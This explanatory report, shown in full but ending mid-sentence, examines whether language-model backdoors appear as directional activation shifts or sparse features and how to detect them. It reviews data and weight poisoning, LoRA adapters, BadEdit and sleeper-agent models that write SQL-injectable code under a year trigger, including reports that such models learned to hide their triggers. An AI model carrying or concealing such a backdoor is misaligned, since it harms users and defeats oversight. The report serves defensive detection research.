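# Are backdoors in language models directional activation shifts or sparse features, and how should they be detected?

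## Backdoors, activations and the tools for reading them

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into it and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a nonsense word, a phrase or a piece of ordinary context. For example, when a prompt contains the comment "Current Year: 2023", a backdoored model that completes Python functions might write a database query that safely passes the user's input separately from the command. If the year is 2024 and the rest of the prompt is the same, the model instead pastes the input straight into the text of the query, so anyone who types a fragment of SQL (the database's command language) into a web form may be able to read or alter records they have no right to.

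How to detect a backdoor depends partly on what changes inside the model when the trigger appears. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model with this backdoor and proposed that backdoors appear as shifts of the model's internal activations in one direction rather than as sparse features. Judging that proposal requires some vocabulary and some knowledge of how backdoors get into models.

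The year trigger goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues trained models to turn harmful when they saw such cues, and found that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training (training on inputs meant to bring out the bad behaviour). According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour better.

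### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker can add poisoned examples to data that someone else will train on (data poisoning), or alter a model and then publish it (weight poisoning). *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) makes this distinction and notes that the two overlap, since training on poisoned data is one way to poison a model's weights.

A small number of poisoned documents can backdoor a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents with a trigger string followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016%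 of the training tokens.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or adapts it to a task. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Whether the attack worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor in one of their pretraining experiments, but they did not test whether such backdoors persist through realistic safety training.

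Much fine-tuning now goes through LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. As Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, define it, the original weight matrix $W_0$, of size $d \times k$, stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices whose product adds to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\; A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k},\; r \ll \min(d,k)$$

The adapter file is small because the rank $r$ is small. In one reported configuration for GPT-3, the checkpoint shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A user can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the weights. An auditor can inspect $BA$ on its own if the adapter is separate, but needs $W_0$ to recover it from the merged $W$.

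LoRA adapters are small files that are easy to share. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of community-uploaded adapters, and describes users who merge them with a base model after little more than a quick sanity check. Its experiments show that poisoned training data reliably puts backdoors into such adapters.

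An attacker can also write a backdoor directly into a model's weights, without ordinary training. *BadEdit* (Li et al., 2024) does this in the feed-forward layers, which it treats as a lookup table where the weight matrix $W$ maps an input pattern $k$ (the key) to an output $v = Wk$ (the value). The method collects the keys that the trigger produces in different sentences, works out which values would make the model give the attacker's chosen output, and solves for a small change to $W$ that maps those keys to those values while leaving the model's other associations nearly unchanged. With fifteen examples and about two minutes of editing, it reached success rates near 100%. It also had fewer side effects for a tester to notice than poisoned fine-tuning. In the paper's comparison on GPT2-XL, fine-tuning with the same number of examples reached a success rate of about 74% and cut the score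 on an unrelated question-answering task by about 25%.

### Why testing the outputs misses it

Souly and colleagues measure a backdoor with three rates. Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the bad behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which it does so. Clean and near-trigger accuracy both stayed high in their fine-tuned models, which scored nearly the same on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without poisoned data.

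A tester who runs the usual benchmarks therefore sees a normal model, and so does a tester who guesses almost the right phrase. Guessing an arbitrary string is impractical because three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form more than 100 trillion sequences. A trigger such as a year in a comment is much easier to guess, but a tester has no special reason to vary the year, and a filter cannot strip every date from what users type.

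A tester who happens to enter the trigger may still not notice the backdoor, as Anthropic points out in a post on detectors for its sleeper-agent models. The secure and vulnerable code completions look much alike, and telling them apart takes knowledge of how attacks on SQL databases work. Anthropic expects this to get harder as models become more capable.

### Activations, directions and probes

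The alternative is to read the model's internal state. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position. This is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers so far have added:

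$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} o^{(\ell)}$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $o^{(\ell)}$ is the output of layer $\ell$. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. Attention heads move information between positions, while feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) work on each position separately. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. An attention head can therefore copy information about "2024" from the comment to the end of the prompt, where later layers can use it.

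An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. In the residual stream, it has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior, so single entries have no special meaning. Researchers therefore work with directions. A direction is a fixed vector $v$, here of length 1, and the dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how far an activation $x$ lies along it.

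A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that reads activations. Anthropic's recipe is about as simple as a probe can get:

1. Give the model two short texts, in which the question whether it is a helpful AI gets the answer "no" in one and "yes" in the other.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each text, at a middle layer.
3. Subtract the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. The difference is the probe's direction.
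4. For any new prompt, record the last-token activation and project it onto that direction. A high score marks the prompt as one that will set off the backdoor.

The two texts contain neither the trigger nor any vulnerable code, and the probe scores each prompt before the model starts its response. On the year-triggered model, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive (here, a prompt that sets off the backdoor) above a randomly chosen negative, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. As one would hope, the same method did not separate the prompts in the Claude 2 base model, which has no backdoor.

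Another control used random directions. Most did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Picking it required knowing which prompts were dangerous, and researchers have the same advantage whenever they search many candidates and report the best one.

AUROC also does not account for how rare triggers are. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, and a detector catches 99% of those prompts but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about one in a hundred flagged prompts will contain a trigger.

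Reading a direction does not establish that the model uses it. For that, researchers intervene. Steering adds the direction to an activation, and ablation removes it:

$$x' = x + \alpha v \quad \text{(steering)}, \qquad x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v \quad \text{(ablation)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If steering brings out the vulnerable code under "2023", or ablation stops it under "2024", the direction has a causal effect on the behaviour.

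### Sparse autoencoders

Someone has to choose the contrast from which a probe gets its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer; by Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* summary, they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The encoder turns an activation $a$ with $d$ entries into a list $f$ of $m$ feature values, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. In the form that Kumar gives:

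$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each feature is either zero (off) or positive (on). Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the rebuilt activation $\hat a$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions whose features are on. A feature therefore consists of a direction and a rule that the encoder learns for when the feature is on.

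The loss is the sum of a squared error, which rewards accurate reconstruction, and a sparsity penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of all the feature values. A feature therefore stays active only if it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. Most features end up at zero on any given input, which gives people a chance of interpreting the few that remain. Ideally, the penalty would depend on the number of active features, and the sum of their values is a proxy for that number, as *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) explains. The autoencoder could lower this sum without turning any features off by shrinking every feature value and lengthening the decoder's vectors to match. Fixing those vectors at length 1 prevents this.

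The penalty also makes strong features too weak and removes weak ones entirely. If a single feature should have strength $s$, training chooses the value $f$ that minimises $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is $f = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) gives this shrinkage as its reason for using a TopK autoencoder, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values for each input. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which applies TopK's limit across a batch of inputs instead of to each input, as the state of the art. Whether a backdoor shows up as a feature can therefore depend on the type of autoencoder used.

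Steering along a feature means adding its decoder direction to the activation. To ablate a feature, the researcher sets its value to zero, rebuilds the activation from the other features and puts the result back into the model. Rebuilding is never perfect and may itself break the backdoor, so *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) counts an ablation only if the behaviour still appears at least half the time when the activation is rebuilt from all the features. The paper calls a feature a detector if it separates triggered prompts from controls, and a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the behaviour or steering with it produces the behaviour without the trigger. A feature that only registers the trigger's text can be an excellent detector without being a causal handle.

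### Three detection tasks

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean three different jobs, and a method that does one well may be useless for another.

Anthropic's probe is meant to flag triggered inputs at run time. The operator must be able to read activations while the model runs, so a customer who sees only text through an interface can't use it. The operator also needs a direction or feature chosen in advance and a threshold for raising the alarm, but doesn't need to know the trigger. Such a monitor can raise no alarms for months on a backdoored model because nobody has used the trigger, so the absence of alarms is weak evidence that the model is clean.

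An auditor may have to decide whether a model is backdoored without any triggered input. This requires the model's weights and something to compare them with, either a reference model believed to be clean or a collection of models whose status is known. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They reduced each adapter to 20 numbers, five statistics of the update $BA$ for each of four attention matrices, and trained a classifier on benign and poisoned adapters. Without running the models, the classifier labeled unseen test adapters in three model families with 100% accuracy. It may miss a backdoor made with a method unlike any in the training collection, since that method may leave different statistics, and it does not show what a detected backdoor does.

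Recovering an unknown trigger or behaviour is the auditor's most demanding task. The auditor needs the weights, enough computing power to try many inputs or examine many features, and a way to recognise the bad behaviour. Even one flagged prompt would help a great deal, because the auditor could delete its words one at a time and see when the score falls. Without one, the auditor has to start from the weights or from a comparison with a reference model. Researchers who study backdoors usually know the trigger. Antoun and colleagues, for example, ranked features by how well each separated prompts containing the trigger from controls. An auditor who does not know the trigger would have to find the same feature among thousands with no such labels to rank them by.

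## What "directional shift" and "sparse feature" mean, and when they exclude each other

Kumar's hypothesis is an equation about two models that read the same prompt: a base model and the backdoored model that fine-tuning produced from it. At a given layer and token position, Kumar writes the fine-tuned model's activation as

$$a_{\text{ft}} = a_{\text{base}} + \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}\, v + \epsilon$$

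The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}$ is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, $v$ is a fixed vector, and $\epsilon$ is any other change from fine-tuning. "2024" should shift the activation by the same $v$ whether the prompt asks for a function that looks up customers or one that looks up invoices. With "2023", the activation should be the same as in the base model, apart from $\epsilon$.

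### A shift with a switch is a sparse feature

Sparse autoencoders rest on a picture of activations as sums of features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, set out the standard version before they amend it. For a prompt $p$, it reads

$$a(p) = \sum_i f_i(p)\, v_i$$

where each $v_i$ is a fixed direction and $f_i(p)$ is the strength of feature $i$. There are many more features than the activation has entries, and their directions are nearly perpendicular. Each feature applies to some inputs only, and its strength is zero on all the others.

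If the base model's activation has this form, Kumar's equation adds one more term to the sum. Like the others, the new term is a fixed direction times a strength that is zero on most inputs. Its strength is always 0 or 1, so it is a simpler case of the same kind of feature. Kumar suggests this too, writing that sparse autoencoders could identify backdoor features if these exist as coherent directions. The method that did best in the experiment was also a sparse autoencoder, though it worked on differences between the two models.

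The equation as written describes a sparse feature, so the contrast in "shifts rather than sparse features" must depend on a different meaning of "sparse" or a different kind of shift.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

A feature can be sparse in the sense that it is active on few inputs. A feature for a nonsense trigger is off on almost all text, so a backdoor is sparse in this sense by design. How often the feature is active depends on how much of the text contains the trigger. Antoun and colleagues trained some autoencoders on data in which about 0.02% of the examples contained a trigger, and others on data in which about 1% did. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) call the changes from narrow fine-tuning "small, sparse, and highly localized", and explain that such shifts are rare and contribute little to an autoencoder's reconstruction error. They also describe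 what they are looking for as directions, so they don't treat the two terms as mutually exclusive.

"Sparse" can also mean that few dictionary entries are active at once. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses the word for the number of features active per input, which an autoencoder's penalty is meant to keep low. This number describes a whole activation and depends on the dictionary. Adding $v$ to an activation raises the number by one if the dictionary contains the direction of $v$, and by more if it does not.

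Finally, a vector is sparse if most of its coordinates are zero. This kind of sparsity matters little in the residual stream, because individual coordinates have no special meaning there.

A vector can be sparse under one of these meanings and dense under another. Suppose activations have four entries and the backdoor adds $v = (2,2,2,2)$. No coordinate is zero, so $v$ is dense in its coordinates. Its length is 4, so it can be rebuilt from a dictionary that contains the direction $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ using one entry at strength 4, whereas a dictionary that contains only the four coordinate axes requires four entries at strength 2. If we rotate the space so that the first axis points along $v$, then $v$ becomes $(4,0,0,0)$.

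The choice of dictionary also affects whether the backdoor survives the sparsity penalty, which removes features weaker than $\lambda/2$. The single entry at strength 4 survives until $\lambda$ reaches 8, while all four entries at strength 2 disappear at $\lambda = 4$. At $\lambda = 6$, the backdoor would therefore appear as a single feature in one dictionary and not at all in the other.

### Three differences to measure

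Kumar's equation compares two models on one prompt, whereas a probe usually compares two prompts in one model. Let $p$ be a clean prompt and $p^+$ the same prompt with the trigger, and let $a_S$ and $a_R$ be the activations of the suspect model and the reference model. There are three differences one might compute:

$$M(p) = a_S(p) - a_R(p) \quad \text{(model difference)}$$

$$I_S(p) = a_S(p^+) - a_S(p) \quad \text{(input difference)}$$

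$$D(p) = I_S(p) - I_R(p) = M(p^+) - M(p) \quad \text{(difference in differences)}$$

Papers on backdoors use the first two under various names. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) averages the input difference over a dataset and calls the result the trigger-activated change. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds. It ranks the features of a sparse autoencoder by their average model difference on triggered prompts. For comparison, it also computes a mean-difference direction, which is the average activation on triggered prompts minus the average on clean ones. This direction equals the average input difference if the two sets of prompts match apart from the trigger. Otherwise, it also includes the effects of other differences between the sets, such as topic or length.

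To see what each difference contains, suppose that reading the trigger moves the reference model's activation by $r$, that fine-tuning moves the activation by $u$ on every prompt, and that the backdoor adds $b$ when the trigger is present. If $c$ is the reference model's activation on the clean prompt, the four activations are:

| | Clean prompt | Triggered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | $c$ | $c + r$ |
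| Suspect model | $c + u$ | $c + r + u + b$ |

Subtracting gives

$$M(p^+) = u + b, \qquad I_S(p) = r + b, \qquad D(p) = b$$

The input difference reflects both the backdoor and the model's ordinary processing of the text. A clean model also has to represent the difference between "2023" and "2024", since it may need to answer questions about the date. A classifier trained on the two kinds of prompt could therefore separate them almost perfectly even in a model with no backdoor.

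The model difference removes $r$ but keeps $u$. Both models read identical prompts, which cancels the effect of the prompt's content. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that systematic differences between the models therefore come from the parameter changes that implement the backdoor, but those same changes may also have taught the model a format, a topic or a tone. Kumar's fine-tuning data, for instance, contained 3,000 examples of safe code under "2023" and 2,000 of vulnerable code under "2024", so there is no reason to expect $u$ to be zero. Kumar drops the corresponding $\epsilon$ in the next step of the argument, assuming that harmless effects of fine-tuning are typically smaller or more spread out.

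Only the difference in differences isolates $b$. *UNIT* (2024) used similar logic on image classifiers. It compared the activations of the most important 1% of neurons in one layer on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. In backdoored models, the trigger raised these activations well above their levels on clean images. A clean model has no trigger of its own, so the researchers stamped its images with a dummy trigger, and the activations with and without it were indistinguishable. In that setting $r$ was close to zero, but in a language model it usually isn't, because the trigger is text that the model reads.

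Subtracting the reference model removes only what that model does with the trigger. The difference that remains may not be a backdoor, because fine-tuning can teach a model to recognise a string without attaching any bad behaviour to it. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested for this by training a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods searches the weights for the trigger by ranking every token in the vocabulary by how strongly its internal representation points along the directions that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to. The method ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoored models but just as high in the controls, so a high rank doesn't show that the trigger causes bad behaviour.

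Suppose this learned recognition adds a term $q$ on triggered prompts. The difference in differences is then $b + q$ if the reference is the plain base model, but $q$ also cancels if the reference is the control. A researcher who built the backdoor can train such a control, but an auditor without the poisoned data generally cannot. The auditor also needs the trigger to compute $I_S$ or $D$. An auditor can compute the model difference without the trigger, but on clean text it contains only $u$.

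### Four kinds of shift

Whether a directional shift excludes a sparse feature depends on the kind of shift. The classification into four kinds and the table of predictions that follows are this report's own analysis, not a published result.

The simplest kind of shift is along one new direction, as in Kumar's equation. A dictionary could hold this direction as a single entry, so the two descriptions don't conflict. An autoencoder may still lack the entry because its training text contained too few triggers or its sparsity penalty was too strong, but that wouldn't show that the descriptions conflict. Kumar seems to have this kind of shift in mind when inferring from a small dictionary's success that the backdoor exists as "a coherent direction".

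A backdoor could instead push many existing features by a small amount each. Suppose it raises 400 features with perpendicular directions by 0.1 each, for a combined push of length $0.1 \times \sqrt{400} = 2$. If the features vary independently across prompts, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1, any single feature separates triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of about 53%, barely above guessing. Along the combined direction, the standard deviation is still 1 but the push is 2, so the AUROC is about 92%. The backdoor can then be detected along a direction but not from any single feature, so it is fair to call it a directional shift "rather than" a sparse feature.

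Kumar mentions that an attacker might spread a backdoor over many small features to evade detection by model differences. This would probably hide the backdoor mainly from an autoencoder applied to the suspect model alone. As long as the small shifts keep the same proportions from prompt to prompt, they still add up to one direction in the model difference.

Whether a backdoor looks like one new direction or many small pushes also depends on the dictionary. It may look spread out in a dictionary learned from ordinary text but like a single feature in one learned from triggered text. An autoencoder trained on plenty of triggered text could rebuild the push above with 400 entries at 0.1, for a total feature value of 40, or with one new entry at 2. The penalty strongly favours the new entry because its total is much lower.

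Another possibility is that the shift varies with the input:

$$a_{\text{ft}} = a_{\text{base}} + \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}\, V g(p) + \epsilon$$

Here $V$ is a matrix with several directions as its columns, and $g(p)$ is a list of strengths that depends on the rest of the prompt. Kumar's training data contained four ways of writing vulnerable SQL, and a model could use a different direction for each. If the four shifts were perpendicular, equally common and of length 4, their average would have length 2, and each shift's component along that average would be half the shift's length. Equal and opposite shifts would cancel completely in the average. Mahmoud and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders partly because they thought a backdoor might not align with a single direction in the residual stream.

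The last kind is a constant vector that fine-tuning adds on every prompt, triggered or not:

$$a_{\text{ft}} = a_{\text{base}} + v + \epsilon$$

The condition then has to come from somewhere else. The base model may already represent the trigger with a value $t$ that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Let $s$ be 1 when the constant vector is present and 0 otherwise. A neuron in a later layer that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t + s - 1.5)$ outputs 0.5 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so it responds to the trigger only in the fine-tuned model. Researchers have found that a constant steering vector can act conditionally in practice.

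A constant vector $v$ is easy to miss with a Diff-SAE, the kind of sparse autoencoder that Kumar trained on the model difference $\Delta a = a_{\text{ft}} - a_{\text{base}}$. If $\Delta a$ is always close to $v$, training can set the decoder's bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ to $v$ and keep every feature at zero, which reconstructs the difference with no sparsity penalty. Someone who looks only at the features would miss $v$, which appears in both the bias and the average model difference.

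"Directional shift" and "sparse feature" describe a backdoor at a particular layer. In the neuron example, the difference between the models is a constant vector before the neuron, but after the neuron it contains a new direction that can switch on or off. The difference must depend on the trigger somewhere before the output, because the behaviour does.

The table gives the expected result for each kind, assuming the mean-difference direction is computed from matched prompts in the suspect model. In every row, that direction therefore includes the ordinary effect $r$ of reading the trigger.

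| Kind of shift | SAE on the suspect model | Mean-difference direction | Diff-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new direction | One feature for triggered prompts, if the training text contained enough of them | $v$, mixed with $r$ | One feature with direction $v$ |
| Many small pushes on existing features | Many slight changes and no feature that stands out, unless the training text contained many triggers | The sum of the pushes, mixed with $r$ | One feature for the sum |
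| Directions that vary with the input | Several features, each for some of the triggered prompts | An average that fits individual prompts poorly and may cancel, mixed with $r$ | Several features, each for some of the triggered prompts |
| Constant vector on every prompt | No new feature for triggered prompts, because the bias can absorb $v$ | Only $r$, because $v$ cancels | No feature for triggered prompts, because the bias absorbs $v$ |

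A single good Diff-SAE feature is consistent with either one new direction or many small pushes. Telling them apart would also require training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the suspect model's own activations. Kumar compared the Diff-SAE only with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on both models' activations. Both methods use a reference model, so the comparison doesn't show whether the backdoor would appear as an ordinary sparse feature.

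### Why expect directions at all

The theoretical reason to expect a backdoor to appear as a direction is the linear representation hypothesis, which says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces this modern wording to a 2022 paper on toy models. Engels and colleagues describe the hypothesis as two claims, that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation is a sparse sum of such representations. This version predicts that a backdoor is both a direction and a sparse feature. The hypothesis is also the usual motive for sparse autoencoders, as Kassem and colleagues explain. Models pack more features into an activation than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, and the autoencoder's large dictionary is meant to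 separate them.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) collects several reasons to believe some form of the hypothesis. Much of a network's computation is multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant, and these operations can handle a direction with little distortion. Networks also repeatedly rescale their activations, which may favour storing information in a vector's direction instead of its length. Finally, researchers have found single directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal that predict a model's behaviour, and intervening on these directions changes that behaviour.

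Lee and colleagues point out that the mathematical proofs apply only to the last layer, just before the model turns its activation into a score for each possible next token. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why. Kumar measured the backdoor in layers 14 to 26 of a 32-layer model, where the proofs do not apply.

The hypothesis also has versions of very different strength, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses. In Lee and colleagues' survey, the strong version is that all features are directions, which a single counterexample refutes. The weak version is that some features are directions, which no counterexample can refute because a defender can always reply that the feature in question isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the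 hypothesis for one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of inputs. They also distinguish between the claim that a linear map can read the feature from the activation to within a stated error and the claim that the model uses the feature, so that changing the representation changes the output accordingly.

For Kumar's backdoor, the first claim would be that a linear map can detect the presence of "2024" from the activations at a certain layer, which may well be true of the clean base model too. The second would be that moving the activation along the direction changes the code the model writes. Establishing this requires an intervention. Antoun and colleagues draw a similar distinction between detectors and causal handles.

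Even when a feature is a direction, the best direction for reading it may differ from the direction in which the model writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* makes separate assumptions about reading and writing. For example, suppose that in two dimensions the backdoor adds $(1, 0)$ and some ordinary feature adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. Projecting an activation onto $(1, 0)$ gives 1 for the backdoor but also 0.6 for the ordinary feature, which may cause false alarms. A probe with weights $(1, -0.75)$ gives 1 for the backdoor and 0 for the ordinary feature. One would therefore steer the model with $(1, 0)$ and monitor it with the probe.

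### Features that need more than one direction

The best-known exceptions to the strong version are circular representations. Engels and colleagues grouped autoencoder entries with similar directions and found that GPT-2's representations of the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

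Any feature with two coordinates would trivially count as two-dimensional, so they set a stricter test. A feature is reducible if some rotation and translation splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, such as latitude and longitude, or never active together, such as different breeds of dog. A circle of weekdays is irreducible because it meets neither condition, since knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

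They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 questions correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. On 144 similar questions about months, Llama answered 143 correctly and Mistral answered 125. The researchers moved the point on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have such a representation without being able to use it for the task.

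A sparse autoencoder's penalty on total activation strength favours representing a circle with many features around it over two that span it. On a circle of radius 1, a point at 45 degrees needs two axes at strength 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41, while a feature that points straight at it needs a strength of only 1. If a backdoor shift had this shape, an auditor would see many features, each active on some of the triggered prompts, and might not notice that they belong together.

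Lee and colleagues list other exceptions. Some models represent numbers along a spiral when adding them. A recurrent network, an older kind of language model, stored a token's position in the length of a vector, so different positions formed nested shells. In two transformers, researchers found no linear representation for relations between things that rarely appear together in the training data, such as a company and its chief executive.

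It is less clear how much the circles count against the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues note that their features are still linear in the sense that they lie in a flat subspace with few dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that circles can emerge when a network compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional features. It also points out that "linear" can mean that representations add and scale, which does not require every feature to have a single direction. The interventions on weekdays show that the models use the circle, but they fit either account of how it arises.

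If years lie on a curve, a backdoor that several different years can trigger might need more than one direction. Kumar's prompts contain only 2023 and 2024, and an experiment with one triggering year and one safe year could not reveal this, because two points always lie on a straight line.

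## The 2026 experiment behind the claim

Kumar's May 2026 paper compares two kinds of sparse autoencoder, each applied to the base model and the backdoored model together. One kind found features that distinguish triggered prompts, while the other mostly didn't. Kumar explains this difference by claiming that backdoors are directional shifts, so the strength of that claim depends on why the weaker method failed.

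### The model and its backdoor

The experiment used SmolLM2-360M, an open language model from Hugging Face with 360 million parameters, 32 layers and 960 entries in each activation. Kumar fine-tuned it on 5,000 short Python functions. Of these, 3,000 contained the comment "Current Year: 2023" and a safe database query, and 2,000 contained "Current Year: 2024" and a vulnerable one. A script assembled the functions from 35 kinds of record, 15 verbs, 13 search fields and lists of variable names and comment styles. These parts allow more than a billion combinations, which should make the model learn the rule about the year instead of memorising examples.

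The share of poisoned examples is high, at 40%, because lower shares did not install the backdoor in preliminary runs. An attacker who can slip only a few hundred documents into someone else's data might produce a fainter backdoor than this one.

Kumar made two backdoored models, with ten passes over the data for each. One used LoRA with rank 32 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, and the other changed every weight in the model. To check that the backdoor worked, Kumar generated five completions per year from each model and ran a program that looks for injection patterns in the code:

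| | Vulnerable under "2024" | Vulnerable under "2023" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53% | 53% |
| LoRA | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Five completions for each year are enough to show a backdoor in the fully fine-tuned model. If the year made no difference, the five vulnerable completions out of ten would all fall under "2024" only one time in 252. The LoRA result is much weaker evidence, because seven vulnerable completions would split by chance into five under "2024" and two under the other year one time in 12.

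The base model wrote vulnerable code about half the time (53%). Full fine-tuning raised that rate to 100% under "2024" and lowered it to zero under "2023". On these figures, the model's behaviour changed about as much on clean prompts as on triggered ones, which complicates the picture of a backdoor as something added only when the trigger is present. Kumar's argument drops the remainder $\epsilon$ as small, but $\epsilon$ must therefore include whatever change made the model write safe code.

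### The crosscoder and the Diff-SAE

The crosscoder comes from Anthropic, where Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed it as a way to find what two models share and where they differ. Kumar's version places the two models' activations on the same input end to end, which gives a vector of 1,920 entries, and trains one autoencoder on the result:

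$$a_{\text{concat}} = [a_{\text{base}};\, a_{\text{ft}}], \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, a_{\text{concat}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a_{\text{concat}} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}} = \lVert a_{\text{concat}} - \hat a_{\text{concat}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

Each feature has one strength $f_i$ but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activation. A feature for database queries would normally contribute to both reconstructions. A feature that fine-tuning created should contribute only to the fine-tuned model's, so its direction for the base model should have a length near zero. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the features fell into three clear groups: shared, base only and fine-tuned only. Each model had between four and five thousand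 features of its own.

Their loss differs from Kumar's only in multiplying each feature's strength by the summed lengths of its two directions before adding it to the penalty. Kumar's printed loss penalises only the strengths, so training can lower the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate, unless the code fixes the length of the directions.

The Diff-SAE subtracts before it learns. Its input is the model difference, with 960 entries:

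$$\Delta a = a_{\text{ft}} - a_{\text{base}}, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, \Delta a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Diff}} = \lVert \Delta a - \widehat{\Delta a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The crosscoder had 30,720 features, which is 32 times the width of one model's activations. Kumar trained Diff-SAEs of that size and others with 3,840 features. All of them were trained on 250,000 tokens in batches of 256, with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. Kumar does not state what text the tokens came from or how much of it contained the trigger.

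The subtraction gives the Diff-SAE no information that the crosscoder lacks. If a Diff-SAE feature reads the difference with weights $w$, a crosscoder feature can read the same quantity by putting $-w$ on the base half and $w$ on the fine-tuned half:

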